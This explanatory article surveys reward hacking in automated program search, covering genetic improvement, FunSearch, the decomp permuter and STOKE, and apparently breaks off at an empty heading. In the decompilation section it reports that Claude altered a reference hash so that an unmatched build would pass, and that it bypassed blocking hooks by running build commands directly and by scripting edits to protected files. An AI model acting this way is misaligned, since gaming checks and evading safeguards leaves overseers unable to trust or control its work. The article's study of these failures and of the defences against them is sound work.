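# Reward hacking in automated code search: how a score can rank wrong program rewrites above correct ones

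## How automated search over program rewrites works, and when a wrong rewrite wins

In automated code search, one program improves another by trial and error. The searching program makes a small change to the code, measures the result, keeps or discards the change, and continues from the version it kept, often for thousands of rounds. Engineers use it to repair bugs, make software faster and, more recently, look for new algorithms. The older branch is called genetic improvement. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) describes it as a search over patches, or sequences of edits to an existing program, and cites a search that made Bowtie2, a widely used DNA-sequencing program, 70 times faster on average. In the newer branch, code evolution, a large language model writes the edits.

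All of these methods use a numerical score to guide the search. The score is a proxy for what designers want from a program, because they can rarely write all of that down in a form a machine can check. Often the proxy is good enough. When it isn't, the search can discard a correct program and return a broken one that scores higher, even though every part of the search works as designed.

### The loop

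A few words need fixing first. A rewrite is a changed version of a program, produced by editing an earlier version. A candidate is a rewrite that the search has just produced and is about to score. The scorer is the program that runs or inspects the candidate and computes its score, which much of the literature calls fitness. The loop then goes like this:

1. The designer supplies a starting program and a scorer.
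2. The search picks a program to work on, at first the starting one, and edits it.
3. It compiles or loads the candidate. Many edits produce code that does not compile or that crashes at once, and most searches drop these or give them the worst possible score.
4. The scorer runs the candidate, usually on a fixed set of inputs, and returns a number.
5. The search compares that number with the scores of earlier programs and decides which ones to build on.
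6. It returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or some candidate reaches a target score.

*Program Repair* (2022) points out in its survey of bug-fixing methods that the search uses the score both to choose which programs to build on and to determine when to stop. An error in the score therefore affects both decisions.

The simplest search loop takes only a few lines of code. *MAGPIE* (2022) presents a tool for improving software performance. Its search starts with an empty list of edits, which represents the unmodified program. Each round adds a random edit to the list or removes one, runs the edited program, and keeps the new list if its score is no worse than the best so far (lower scores are better). The training runs had a budget of 1,000 evaluations. Because a new list only has to match the best score, an edit that leaves the score unchanged can stay in, even if it changes the program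 in ways the scorer does not measure.

Many systems keep a population of programs instead of one current best. GenProg, a bug-repair tool, is the standard example. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (Ding, 2020) describes GenProg as changing code one statement at a time and recombining candidates by splicing edits from one into another. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherit their edits.

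A language model can replace random mutation and recombination, and its training on human code makes its suggestions much more likely to be sensible than random edits. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which each prompt holds two programs from the population, sorted by score, and the model writes the next version. The system discards candidates that run out of time or memory or produce invalid output, then scores and stores the others. Otherwise the search loop is nearly the same. FunSearch picks groups of programs with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* controls how strongly the search favours high scores. A group that leads another by *T* is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked, whether its lead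 comes from a better algorithm or a mistake in the scorer.

### Why designers give partial credit

The most obvious score is pass-or-fail, which gives a program 1 if it does the job and 0 if it does not, but this treats all failures alike. Suppose a repair needs three particular edits, and a random edit has one chance in a thousand of being the next one needed. Under a pass-or-fail score, the search must hit all three at once, which takes about a billion tries. If the score instead rises after each correct edit, the search can keep that edit and look for the next one, so it needs only about 3,000 tries.

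Researchers often picture the scores of all possible programs as a landscape, where a higher point means a higher score. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on search-based software testing, calls a region of constant score a plateau. It calls a landscape a needle in a haystack when it is almost entirely flat, with one narrow way in to the solution. A pass-or-fail score tends to produce a needle in a haystack. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore recommend FunSearch for problems with "rich" feedback. MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, fits because the number of satisfied clauses serves directly as a score. They place theorem proving outside the method's scope because it is unclear how to give a half-finished proof a useful score.

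The search therefore uses a graded score, which gives partial credit for near misses. In bug repair, this score is usually the fraction of tests passed. Some scores are finer-grained. *RePurr* (2025), on repairing learners' programs in block-based languages, gives one point for each test passed and, for each failed test, the fraction of its assertions (individual checks) that held. A program that passes three of four assertions before failing earns 0.75 points for that test.

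It is less clear how much this helps in practice. GenProg counts the tests each candidate passes, but Ding notes that its landscape still has large plateaus because many different candidates pass the same number. When only one test exposes the bug, as is common, there may be no intermediate score between the broken program and the repaired one. *A Survey on Automated Program Repair Techniques* (2023) reports experiments in which a finer-grained score made no significant difference to the results, for unknown reasons.

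Partial credit can also help a wrong program win. Under strict pass or fail, a program that gets one case wrong scores zero and is dropped. Under a graded score, it keeps most of its points, and it can make up the rest if the score also rewards something else, such as speed. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using language models to improve computer systems, gives two sound pieces of advice that are in tension. Its guidelines recommend smooth reward functions to support incremental search, and they also warn that generated programs exploit loopholes in the scorer.

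### When the wrong rewrite wins

A rewrite is correct if it does what the designer intends on every relevant input, regardless of its score. Let *p* be a correct rewrite, *q* an incorrect one, and *s* a score for which higher is better. The wrong rewrite wins when *s*(*q*) > *s*(*p*). A longer run then gives the search more chances to find *q*, and a search that selects by score will prefer *q* even if it also finds *p*. A search may also return *q* because bad luck or a small budget kept it from generating *p*, which a longer run might fix.

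The definition resembles one from the theory of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by maximising a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and its stand-in "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of behaviours in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count. The definition applies even if a particular search never reaches such a pair.

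In an invented example, a programmer has a correct but slow function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4 and, if it is divisible by 100, also by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The programmer wants a faster version and scores each candidate as the fraction of ten tests passed plus 0.1 times the speed-up over the original. One test is the year 1900. The search produces a correct rewrite *p* that is slightly faster, and a rewrite *q* that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4.

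| Version | Tests passed | Speed-up | Score | Score if the 1900 test is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 10 of 10 | 1.0x | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct rewrite *p* | 10 of 10 | 1.2x | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| "Divisible by 4", *q* | 9 of 10 | 3.0x | 1.20 | 1.30 |

With all ten tests in place, *q* still wins, 1.20 to 1.12, because the weights penalize its error too little relative to the reward for speed. If *w* is the weight on speed, *q* scores 0.9 + 3*w* and *p* scores 1 + 1.2*w*, so *q* wins whenever *w* is above about 0.056. Lowering *w* to 0.05 puts *p* ahead, 1.06 to 1.05, but if a later edit brings *q* to 4x, it scores 1.10 and wins again. Adding tests can make the problem worse. If the suite gains 90 ordinary years, all of which *q* gets right, the failure on 1900 lowers its score by only one hundredth of a point instead of a tenth. A gate, meaning a pass-or-fail condition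 that a candidate must meet before its score counts, works better here. If candidates must pass every test before speed counts, *q* is rejected however fast it runs.

Without the year 1900 in the tests, both rewrites pass all nine that remain. They then differ only in speed, where *q* wins by 1.30 to 1.12. Any positive weight on speed ranks *q* first, a weight of zero gives a tie, and a negative weight would put *p* ahead only by rewarding slowness. Both also pass the gate. No choice of weights can reveal the error, because nothing the scorer measured depends on it. The programmer needs new information, such as a test for 1900 or a comparison with the original function over a full 400-year cycle.

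This second fault is easy to commit. The "divisible by 4" rule gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, so ten test years picked at random from a cycle would miss all three about 93% of the time. In a real example, Ding ran GenProg on four bugs in short student programs and got 25 patches, each of which passed every test used in the search. He then checked the patches against held-out tests, which the search never sees. Thirteen of the 25 failed, each on exactly one test. Four bugs is a small sample, and Ding presents the results as preliminary.

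Either fault can lead the search to return a fast, broken function, but the individual test results show which one occurred. If *p* and *q* differ in any of these results, a better rule for combining them could in principle rank the two programs correctly. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) observes that two candidates can pass the same fraction of tests while passing different tests, so the individual results are worth keeping.

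### Reward hacking without a hacker

Researchers call this kind of result reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of a gap in the scorer, not because it does the task. A search doesn't need cunning to find one. In the leap-year example, the original function checks that the year is divisible by 4, *and* that it is either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. Deleting everything after the "and" leaves *q*. A search that deletes pieces of code at random can therefore reach *q* in a single step, and the shorter code is likely to be faster too. Finding *p* requires a real improvement to the function.

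In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of anecdotes from researchers who run evolutionary searches, and observed that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. In one case from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scored by how little stress the landing put on the aircraft and its pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator and sometimes came out as zero, which earned a perfect score. The search had no foresight and no model of the simulator. It only varied programs and kept the ones that scored well, so the case shows that reward hacking doesn't require intent. The anecdotes were chosen because they surprised people, so they can't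 be used to estimate how often such things happen.

The search does not need evolution either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested a method that draws programs independently from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. This method still depends on the score, and it often performed about as well as much more elaborate systems. The study also shows that a noisy score can mislead even when there is no loophole to exploit. In searches for procedures to answer competition maths questions, winners were picked on about 100 evaluations each. Their accuracy then dropped by more than 10% on new questions, compared with about 5% for a simple procedure designed by hand. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions. Much of the rest is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to belong to a program that did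 well by chance.

Preventing candidate programs from changing the scorer solves only part of the problem. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, cannot modify the evaluation function that the user supplies, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). That rule would not stop the leap-year rewrite, which leaves its scorer alone and scores well because it quickly returns correct answers for the years in the test.

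A search returns its highest-scoring program, so even a rare exploit can win. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited searches for programs that schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The highest-scoring program scored about five times the baseline but scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. Programs of this kind ranked first in only 3 of the 120 runs. In the worst of those runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

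## Matching decompiled code to a binary by random edits

The source code of old console games is rarely public, so hobbyists try to recreate it from the machine code. In matching decompilation, they look for C code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game, working one function at a time. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* lists *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* among the finished games. A matching project can check its result by comparing two files, while projects that accept C that merely behaves like the original need some other way to show that it does.

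A C function can do the same job as the original and still fail that comparison because it compiles to different bytes. The compiler chooses which of the processor's registers (its small set of storage slots) will hold each value, how to order the instructions, and where to keep temporary data in memory, and these choices can differ between two equivalent functions. Someone may understand a function completely and still have a few dozen instructions that use the wrong registers. Lewis writes in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that going from a 99.9% match to a full one can involve thousands of tiny variations in the C code.

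*Decomp permuter* (Lindholm, 2019) automates this trial and error. The user supplies the compiled code to match, a C file containing one function, and a script that runs the compiler. The permuter makes random edits to the C, compiles the results and compares them with the target. Unlike the leap-year search, which started from a correct program, this one starts from somebody's guess, and only the binary is certain to be right.

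### What the random edits can change

zeldaret, a group that decompiles Zelda games, keeps an older copy of the permuter's editing code in its repository for *Majora's Mask*. The code defines 25 kinds of edit and gives each a weight, which sets how often the permuter tries it. These weights are separate from the penalties in the score. In newer versions, Lindholm explains, the default weights depend on the compiler.

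The permuter makes many edits that should not affect what the function computes, because they can change how the compiler assigns registers, sometimes in a distant part of the function. It may insert `x = x;`, combine a number with zero in a way that leaves it unchanged, or wrap a few lines in `if (1) { ... }`, a condition that always holds.

Other edits can change the function's behaviour. The most common one, at about a third of all draws, calculates an expression earlier than before and stores the result in a variable. Suppose the C file contains these two lines:

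```
reset(p);
n = p->count + 1;
```

The edit can turn them into:

```
new_var = p->count + 1;
reset(p);
n = new_var;
```

If `reset` sets the count to zero, the first version always gives 1, while the second gives the old count plus 1. The permuter checks that it isn't moving the calculation above a line that assigns a new value to one of the variables involved, here `p`, but it doesn't check whether a function call changes the data that `p` points to. According to a TODO comment in its code, the edit should "also fail on moving past function calls, or possibly-aliasing writes". (An aliasing write changes the same data under another name.) When the edit creates a new variable for an integer, it gives that variable a random integer type 30% of the time, and a type that is too small cuts off large values.

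The permuter can also change how the C file declares other functions. One edit picks a function, often one that the code calls, and changes its return type or the type of one of its parameters. If the edit picks the return type and the function returns a value, the new type has a 20% chance of being `void`, which means the function returns nothing. According to a code comment, the tool should perhaps avoid this when the code uses the result, "but eh, it's annoying to tell". Based on the weights, about one edit in 620 makes this change, so a run of a million edits would try it roughly 1,600 times. If the code uses the result, the compiler will normally reject the candidate. Otherwise the candidate survives with a false declaration, which can conflict with other files that do use the result.

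At least two edits in the list can delete a function call, although no edit has that as its stated purpose. One moves a statement to a random position without checking whether that position is after a `return`. A call placed after a `return` never runs, and an optimizing compiler may omit it. The other removes parts of the code that "might be unnecessary", including the conditions of some `if` statements. Removing a condition that contains a call, as in `if (is_ready())`, also removes the call.

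It makes sense to allow such edits because the starting guess may be wrong, and a tool that always preserved its meaning could never correct it. For example, the called function may in fact return nothing, or the original programmer may have calculated the value earlier. The permuter can use the comparison with the binary to settle these questions, provided that the comparison ranks the candidates sensibly.

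### How the permuter scores a candidate

To compute the score, the permuter disassembles both pieces of compiled code into readable listings with one instruction per line. It then lines up the listings and adds a penalty for each difference. Lindholm explains that the penalty depends on whether two lines use the same instruction, appear in a different order or don't match at all. Lower scores are better, and 0 means a full match, so a wrong rewrite ranks above the correct one when its score is lower.

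The score is graded, so the permuter can keep an edit that fixes three registers and then search for a way to fix the fourth.

The score measures how similar the listings look, which is a poor guide to whether the programs behave alike. If the compiler swaps two registers throughout a function, dozens of lines may differ even though the function does the same thing. But a single changed instruction can reverse a condition and make the function do the opposite of what it should.

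Suppose each line with a wrong register adds 5 penalty points and each missing instruction adds 100. These values are invented for illustration and do not come from the permuter's scorer file. The target contains a function call that takes two instructions. One candidate keeps the call but uses the wrong register on 50 lines, so its penalty is 250. In another, a random edit has removed the call, and the compiler happens to assign all the remaining registers correctly, so its penalty is only 200. The scorer therefore ranks the candidate without the call first, even though it is the wrong one.

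| Candidate | Lines with a wrong register | Missing instructions | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Loses the call | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| Full match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the 50 register differences are harmless, the first candidate does everything the original does. The second skips part of the work but still scores 50 points better.

A larger penalty for missing instructions would only raise the number of register fixes needed to outweigh a lost call. With penalties of 5 points for a register difference and 100 for a missing instruction, removing the call improves the score whenever it fixes more than 40 register differences. Doubling the penalty for a missing instruction raises that threshold to 80, which a long function can still exceed. A very high penalty would prevent this mistake, but it would also discourage edits that temporarily remove an instruction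 on the way to a better version.

The winning candidate can also be a dead end, no closer to a full match despite its better score. A full match requires restoring the call. If that brings back the 50 register differences, the score rises from 200 to 250, and a search that accepts only lower scores will reject the change.

Lindholm calls the scoring "far from a perfect system" and suggests looking at the "register diff graph", presumably meaning the pattern of which registers have replaced which. If the 50 differences all came from one swap, a score based on this pattern could count them as a single mistake, with a penalty of perhaps 5 points instead of 250. The candidate that keeps the call would then easily get the better score. But this would help only when the differences form such a pattern.

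Comparing bytes instead of instructions doesn't solve the problem either. *Evolving Exact Decompilation* (Schulte, Ruchti, Noonan and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary search for C code that compiles to the exact bytes of a given program, called byte-equivalent decompilation. The search combined pieces of human-written code from a large database and scored candidates by how closely their compiled bytes resembled the target's. Human-written pieces probably make the results more readable than random edits do, but a similarity score of this kind can still rank the wrong candidate first. On the Nintendo 64, each instruction takes four bytes. If the penalty were one point for each missing or differing byte, the lost call in the example would add 8 points and the 50 lines with wrong registers would add at least 50, so the broken candidate would win by an even wider margin.

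### The permuter and Claude in Snowboard Kids 2

Lindholm recommends using the permuter at the end of the job, when mostly register differences remain. He notes that people can often fix reordered code or functional differences by hand, and that neither the scorer nor the random edits handle them well. The tool often finds "nonsensical changes" that improve the registers by accident, so he expects the user to review the output and pick out the sensible ones. The score only has to produce a shortlist, because a user who notices that a candidate has lost a call can discard it.

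Lewis tried to automate that step too. He was decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude had helped him raise the share of matched code from about 25% to 58%, but progress then slowed because the remaining functions were harder. Combining Claude with the permuter seemed natural, since Claude could work out a function's structure and the permuter could then try millions of small changes to match the last few percent. Claude could run the permuter only when a function was already more than 95% matched.

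That threshold follows Lindholm's advice, but code that meets it can still contain the mistake in the example. If the percentage is simply the share of instructions that match, a candidate for a 400-instruction function can lose a two-instruction call and still score 99.5%.

According to Lewis, the permuter worked towards a higher match percentage at the expense of correctness. A small reordering might raise the percentage by changing the registers or by deleting a function call that the original contained. The permuter also added odd code, such as loops that run only once and variables reused for unrelated purposes. These changes sometimes helped, but often did not.

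Claude then made the problem worse by treating these artefacts as meaningful. It kept the strange code and built its next attempts around it, which used up tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model) with little progress. The problem began before Claude started work, because the version it received had been chosen by score, and Claude's edits then made that version harder to abandon.

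Lewis tried several times to limit this problem and then removed the permuter entirely. In his view, its occasional successes did not justify the clean-up and instability. The permuter also made it harder for him to intervene, because the code drifted into forms that no person would choose to write. The problem was serious enough for an experienced user to give up the tool, but his account can't show how common such errors are, because it covers one project and he doesn't say how often the permuter deleted a call or how many matches it found.

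### Using only perfect matches

A later benchmark kept the permuter but ignored its partial successes. GambiConf presented a decompilation pipeline called Mizuchi and tested it on 60 functions, 30 each from *Sonic Advance 3*, a Game Boy Advance game, and *Animal Forest*, a Nintendo 64 game. Each set had ten easy, ten medium and ten hard functions, ranked by a statistical estimate of difficulty. The pipeline ran three times on each game, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with at most 12 attempts per function.

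For each function, a conventional decompiler called m2c first writes a draft in C. Mizuchi compiles the draft, compares it with the target and may run the permuter on it. If neither step produces a perfect match, Claude takes over, starting from the draft. Whenever Claude finds a better version, the permuter starts working on a copy in the background. If the permuter finds a perfect match, the pipeline accepts it and stops. Otherwise, Claude never sees the permuter's output.

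Across six runs, the pipeline matched an average of 74% of the functions. On *Animal Forest*, the permuter turned Claude's code into a perfect match seven times over three runs. In two of those runs, its random edits also matched one function directly from the m2c draft. In the third, the permuter didn't find that match, and Claude also failed to match the function, with nine of its 12 attempts identical to its first.

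Seven is a small share of the roughly 133 successful matches across both games, so the permuter can't explain most of the 74%. Its results also depend on the compiler. On *Sonic Advance 3*, the conventional tools matched nothing on their own. GambiConf suggests that the permuter did better on *Animal Forest* because Lindholm originally designed it for IDO, the compiler used to build that game.

The pipeline still uses the permuter's flawed score. During a background run, a candidate that has lost a call can rank above one that has kept it, so the permuter may spend time on the wrong candidate and Mizuchi may miss a match it might otherwise have found. The bad ranking doesn't affect Claude, which continues from its own code. It also can't make the pipeline accept code that only almost matches, because the pipeline never accepts a version on its score alone.

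This rule also discards useful information. Lindholm points out that even a nonsensical edit can show which part of a function needs to change. GambiConf therefore considers giving Claude a partial result when it is much better than Claude's current version, but advises caution because of Lewis's experience. That comparison would again use the score, so it would bring back the risk of choosing a broken candidate. A separate check that every call in the target is still present would catch the mistake in the example, but not a calculation moved to the wrong place.

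The results do not prove that accepting only perfect matches is the better method, because nobody ran the same functions with and without partial results from the permuter. The two projects also faced different problems. Lewis worked on the difficult remainder of a largely finished game, while GambiConf left *Snowboard Kids 2* out of the benchmark because it had few easy functions left. The benchmark does show that the permuter can find real matches even when nobody trusts its ranking of the failures.

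### What a full match guarantees

A full match deserves more trust because it doesn't depend on the choice of test cases or on how heavily the penalties weigh wrong registers against a missing call. If two functions have exactly the same machine code and run in the same environment, they do the same thing on every input, including any bugs in the original. The permuter's score is therefore reliable only at its best value, when every byte matches and the candidate is safe to accept. Short of that, a function that scores 5 may be broken while one that scores 250 works.

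Even a candidate that scores 0 can differ from the target in its bytes, because the permuter by default ignores differences in stack positions, the places in memory where a function keeps its temporary data. Lindholm provides an option to count these differences, but warns that the permuter is currently bad at fixing them. The safest final test is to compare the candidate's bytes with the target's.

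Lewis's project made that comparison with a SHA1 hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The project stored the original game's hash, and the rebuilt game had to produce the same one. If even one byte differed, the two hashes would almost certainly differ.

When Claude could not get one function to match, it changed the reference hash used by this check, so a pass no longer meant that the rebuilt game matched the original. Claude was working unsupervised, and Lewis had to undo everything it had done after that point. The permuter's bad rankings came from a score that worked as designed, and better penalties might have improved them. Changing the penalties would not have helped here, because Claude had changed the reference hash itself.

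Lewis responded with hooks, small programs that run before Claude takes an action and can block it. He set them up to prevent four things:

- changing the reference hash;
- skipping the tests when saving work to the project;
- building the game with anything other than the approved script, which also verifies the result;
- editing files that other tools generate automatically.

The hooks greatly reduced such actions, but Claude still found ways round some hooks. When one blocked the `make` command, which builds the program, Claude ran the commands that `make` would have run. In another case, it wrote a Python script to edit a protected file. Lewis still considers hooks better than written instructions alone. Mizuchi restricts Claude further. Claude works in a sandbox, cannot change project files or build settings, and can only submit C code for the pipeline to check. Keeping the check outside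 Claude's control also protects against honest mistakes. In the benchmark, Claude often wrongly concluded that its code matched perfectly, and the separate comparison caught the error.

Even with the right hash and a protected check, a full match is weak evidence that the C code is good. People who decompile programs use the term "fake match" for code that compiles to the right bytes but is clearly not what the original programmer wrote. The permuter can produce these too. One of its edits changes `a > b` to `a + 1 > b + 1`, and a comment beside it warns that it "can produce fake matches sometimes". GambiConf raises the more extreme possibility that a model that only has to match the bytes could copy parts of the original assembly listing into the C file using `asm()`, which inserts assembly instructions directly. The result would pass the comparison even though those parts had not been decompiled.

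Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the project's purpose. Copied assembly is enough if the only goal is a program that behaves exactly like the original, but not if people also want to read and modify the code. No comparison of bytes can detect that problem. Lewis had a milder version of it. Some of Claude's early matches used awkward code that worked but was a poor example when Claude later worked on similar functions, so Lewis had Claude go back and clean up functions one at a time. An intact byte comparison also helps with this cleanup, because it detects any edit that changes the compiled game.

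## Making machine code faster by random edits: STOKE

An ordinary compiler improves code in small, safe steps, such as deleting an instruction whose result is never used or replacing a multiplication with a faster addition. A superoptimizer looks for the fastest sequence of instructions that does the same job, even if no chain of safe steps leads to it. The first one, by Massalin, tried every short sequence in turn and took the first that matched the original program on a set of tests. It could find sequences of up to 12 instructions, but only when the search was limited to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. A modern 64-bit x86 processor has nearly 400.

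*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) replaced exhaustive search with random edits. Its tool, STOKE, takes machine code that a compiler produced with optimizations switched off, called the target. STOKE edits instructions at random, looking for a faster rewrite that behaves the same way. It runs the rewrite and the target and compares their results, whereas the permuter compares how two pieces of code look. STOKE can get the right answer for any input by running the target.

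### Adding up wrong bits and clock cycles

STOKE's score is a cost, so lower is better. For a target *T* and a rewrite *R*, it has two parts:

*c*(*R*; *T*) = eq(*R*; *T*) + perf(*R*; *T*)

The first term measures how far the rewrite's behaviour is from the target's, and it is zero only if the two behave alike on every input. The second estimates running time. Timing every candidate would take too long, so STOKE adds up the typical latency of each instruction, in clock cycles. This estimate ignores the processor's ability to run several instructions at once, so at the end of a search STOKE times the rewrites whose cost is within 20% of the lowest and returns the fastest. (The formula printed in 2012 for the second term has the wrong sign and would reward slow code. The released program, StanfordPL's *STOKE*, adds the rewrite's latency to its correctness cost.)

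Ideally, a proof would settle the correctness term for every candidate. But the solver managed well under 100 proofs a second on the benchmarks, while STOKE's emulator could run just under 500,000 tests in the same time. During the search, STOKE therefore relies on tests, 32 per target by default, with random inputs unless the user specifies otherwise. For each test *t*, it adds three numbers:

eq′(*R*; *T*) = Σ*ₜ* [reg(*t*) + mem(*t*) + err(*t*)]

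Here reg is the Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) between the two programs' output registers, and mem is the same count for outputs in memory. The last term, err, penalizes faults. It adds one point for an access to a forbidden memory address, one for a floating-point exception and two for reading a register or memory location that holds no defined value. A fault therefore adds about as much to the score as one or two wrong bits. The sample settings for the released program add 9,999 points for a crash.

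Adding the two terms lets a gain in speed offset errors. If removing a three-cycle instruction makes one bit wrong in one of the 32 tests, the cost falls by three for speed and rises by one for the error. The wrong program therefore ranks above the correct one, as the "divisible by 4" rule did when speed had too much weight.

### Which edits survive

About half of STOKE's edits change an operand, which is a register or constant that an instruction works on. The rest change an instruction's type, swap two instructions, or replace one with a random instruction or a blank, in roughly equal proportions. Blanks can turn into instructions and back, so the program can grow and shrink.

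Let *R* be the current rewrite and *R\** the edited version. STOKE always accepts *R\** if its cost is no higher. Otherwise it accepts *R\** with probability

exp(−β [*c*(*R\**) − *c*(*R*)])

where β controls how strict the search is. (One equation in the paper divides the costs instead of subtracting them, but the bound derived from it uses the difference.) The experiments set β to 0.1, so STOKE accepts an edit that adds 10 points about 37% of the time and one that adds 50 points about 0.7% of the time. Under this rule, a search could escape the dead end in the permuter example, where restoring the lost call adds 50 points, about once in 150 attempts.

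This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing random samples. In the long run, it visits each program with a frequency proportional to exp(−β*c*), so it spends most of its time on programs with low cost. The rule also lets STOKE draw its random number before testing a candidate, calculate the highest cost it would accept, and stop testing as soon as the candidate exceeds that cost. On one benchmark, this nearly tripled the number of candidates it could try per second.

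### The right value in the wrong register

Counting wrong bits can be a poor guide to how close a program is to working. Suppose the target adds 1 to a four-bit number and leaves the result in register A. For the input 0100 (4), the right answer is 0101 (5). Candidate 1 leaves 0100 unchanged in A, so only one bit is wrong. Candidate 2 adds correctly but puts 0101 in register B and leaves the inverse, 1010, in A. All four bits of A are wrong, so the strict count ranks candidate 2 far below candidate 1, which does no arithmetic.

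Schkufza and colleagues relaxed the count. For each output, STOKE looks at every register of the same width, counts the wrong bits in each, and adds a small penalty *w* if the register is not the intended one. It then uses the lowest total. With a penalty of 1, as in the paper's own illustration, candidate 2 gets 0 + 1 = 1 on this test, which ties it with candidate 1. A second test, with the input 0111 (7), breaks the tie:

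| Input | Right answer | Candidate | Register A | Register B | Strict distance | Relaxed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0101 | 1 | 0100 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |
| 0100 | 0101 | 2 | 1010 | 0101 | 4 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 1 | 0111 | 1111 | 4 | 4 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 2 | 0111 | 1000 | 4 | 1 |

Over both tests, candidate 1 has the better (lower) strict count, 5 to 8, and candidate 2 has the better relaxed count, 2 to 5. Candidate 2 needs only one more step to be correct, which is to copy B into A.

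On a multiplication routine, the relaxed version reached a cost of zero, while the strict version did barely better than blind random search in the same time. Schkufza and colleagues explain this as a kind of parallel search, since one rewrite can contain several calculations in different registers and the score credits whichever comes closest.

The ranking depends on the size of the penalty. The experiments used 3, which would put candidate 1 ahead again in this example, by 5 to 6. In a 64-bit register, where a wrong value can easily differ in dozens of bits, a penalty of 3 is small. But a wrong value that is always less than three bits off still scores better than a right value in the wrong place.

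STOKE's score can favor a useless program over a nearly correct one, as it does for a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two. The answer in binary contains a single 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. Over 32 tests, its penalty is 32 points, while a program that computes every answer correctly but leaves it in the wrong register gets a penalty of 96. The always-zero program also contains no part of the right calculation for the search to build on. STOKE failed to build this function from scratch, along with two others for which a useless program also produces output close to the correct answer. More generally, the method struggles when a long calculation ends in a single yes or no, because almost no answer can be partly right.

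The relaxed count also introduces its own errors. It rewards programs that compute the right value but never put it in the right register, and the more registers it checks, the more likely one is to hold a similar value by accident. In the second test above, a leftover zero in B would bring the count to only 2 (one wrong bit plus the penalty), even though the program never computed anything there. If a function has two outputs, the formula can also count the same register as a match for both.

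### Why STOKE keeps incorrect programs

Rejecting every incorrect program would avoid these rankings but make the search much less useful. Schkufza and colleagues found that an early version of STOKE could make unoptimized code as good as a good compiler's output but rarely matched code written by experts. The expert version often uses a different algorithm. A random walk will almost never reach it through small edits that keep the program correct, because it would have to build the new calculation alongside the old one, slowing the program in the meantime, and delete the old one only at the end.

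STOKE splits the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts with random instructions and looks for programs that do the same job as the target, regardless of speed. The optimization phase starts with a program known to be correct and scores edits on both correctness and speed. Even in this phase, STOKE may pass through broken programs, because a later edit can make a faulty shortcut correct.

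A sample run by StanfordPL shows that the lowest-cost candidate can be wrong during the search. The target program counts the 1s in a 64-bit number. At one point, the lowest-cost candidate has a cost of 9 and consists of one instruction that clears a single bit of the input and another that returns, so it doesn't count anything. The best candidate that passes the tests is a loop with a cost of 15. STOKE keeps a separate record of the best candidate that has passed verification and returns that one, even if a broken candidate has a lower cost. The search later finds a single processor instruction that does the whole count.

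### How the equivalence check decides

When a candidate passes every test, STOKE can run an equivalence check, which tries to prove that the candidate behaves like the target on all inputs. The check translates both programs into logical formulas that describe how each instruction changes the registers and memory. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to look for a starting state that makes the outputs differ. STOKE accepts the rewrite as equivalent if the solver proves that no such state exists, and adds the state to the tests as a counterexample if the solver finds one.

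Suppose every test for the counting function uses a number below 2³². The processor has one instruction that counts the 1s in all 64 bits and another that counts only those in the lower 32. Both pass every test, so they get the same correctness score. The solver might then return 2³², whose only 1 is in the upper half. The target gives 1 and the 32-bit instruction gives 0, so the wrong rewrite fails the new test. StanfordPL warns about this mistake in its usage instructions, and recommends including numbers longer than 32 bits in the tests or using the equivalence check with a large enough limit.

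As in the leap-year example, the tests are missing a case, but here the solver supplies it, so nobody has to think of the year 1900. Schkufza and colleagues report that, in practice, STOKE needed few failed proofs before its tests predicted correctness well.

The new test changes the score only slightly. The 32-bit instruction gets one bit wrong on it, which adds a one-point penalty, and a fast enough candidate could still rank first despite that penalty. The check keeps such a candidate out of the final result because it rejects any candidate that fails it, whatever the score.

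The guarantee applies only if the user runs the proof. StanfordPL's sample search scores rewrites on eight tests and verifies them on 1,016 held-out tests without a solver, so "verified" there means only that the rewrite also passed the held-out tests.

### What the search found

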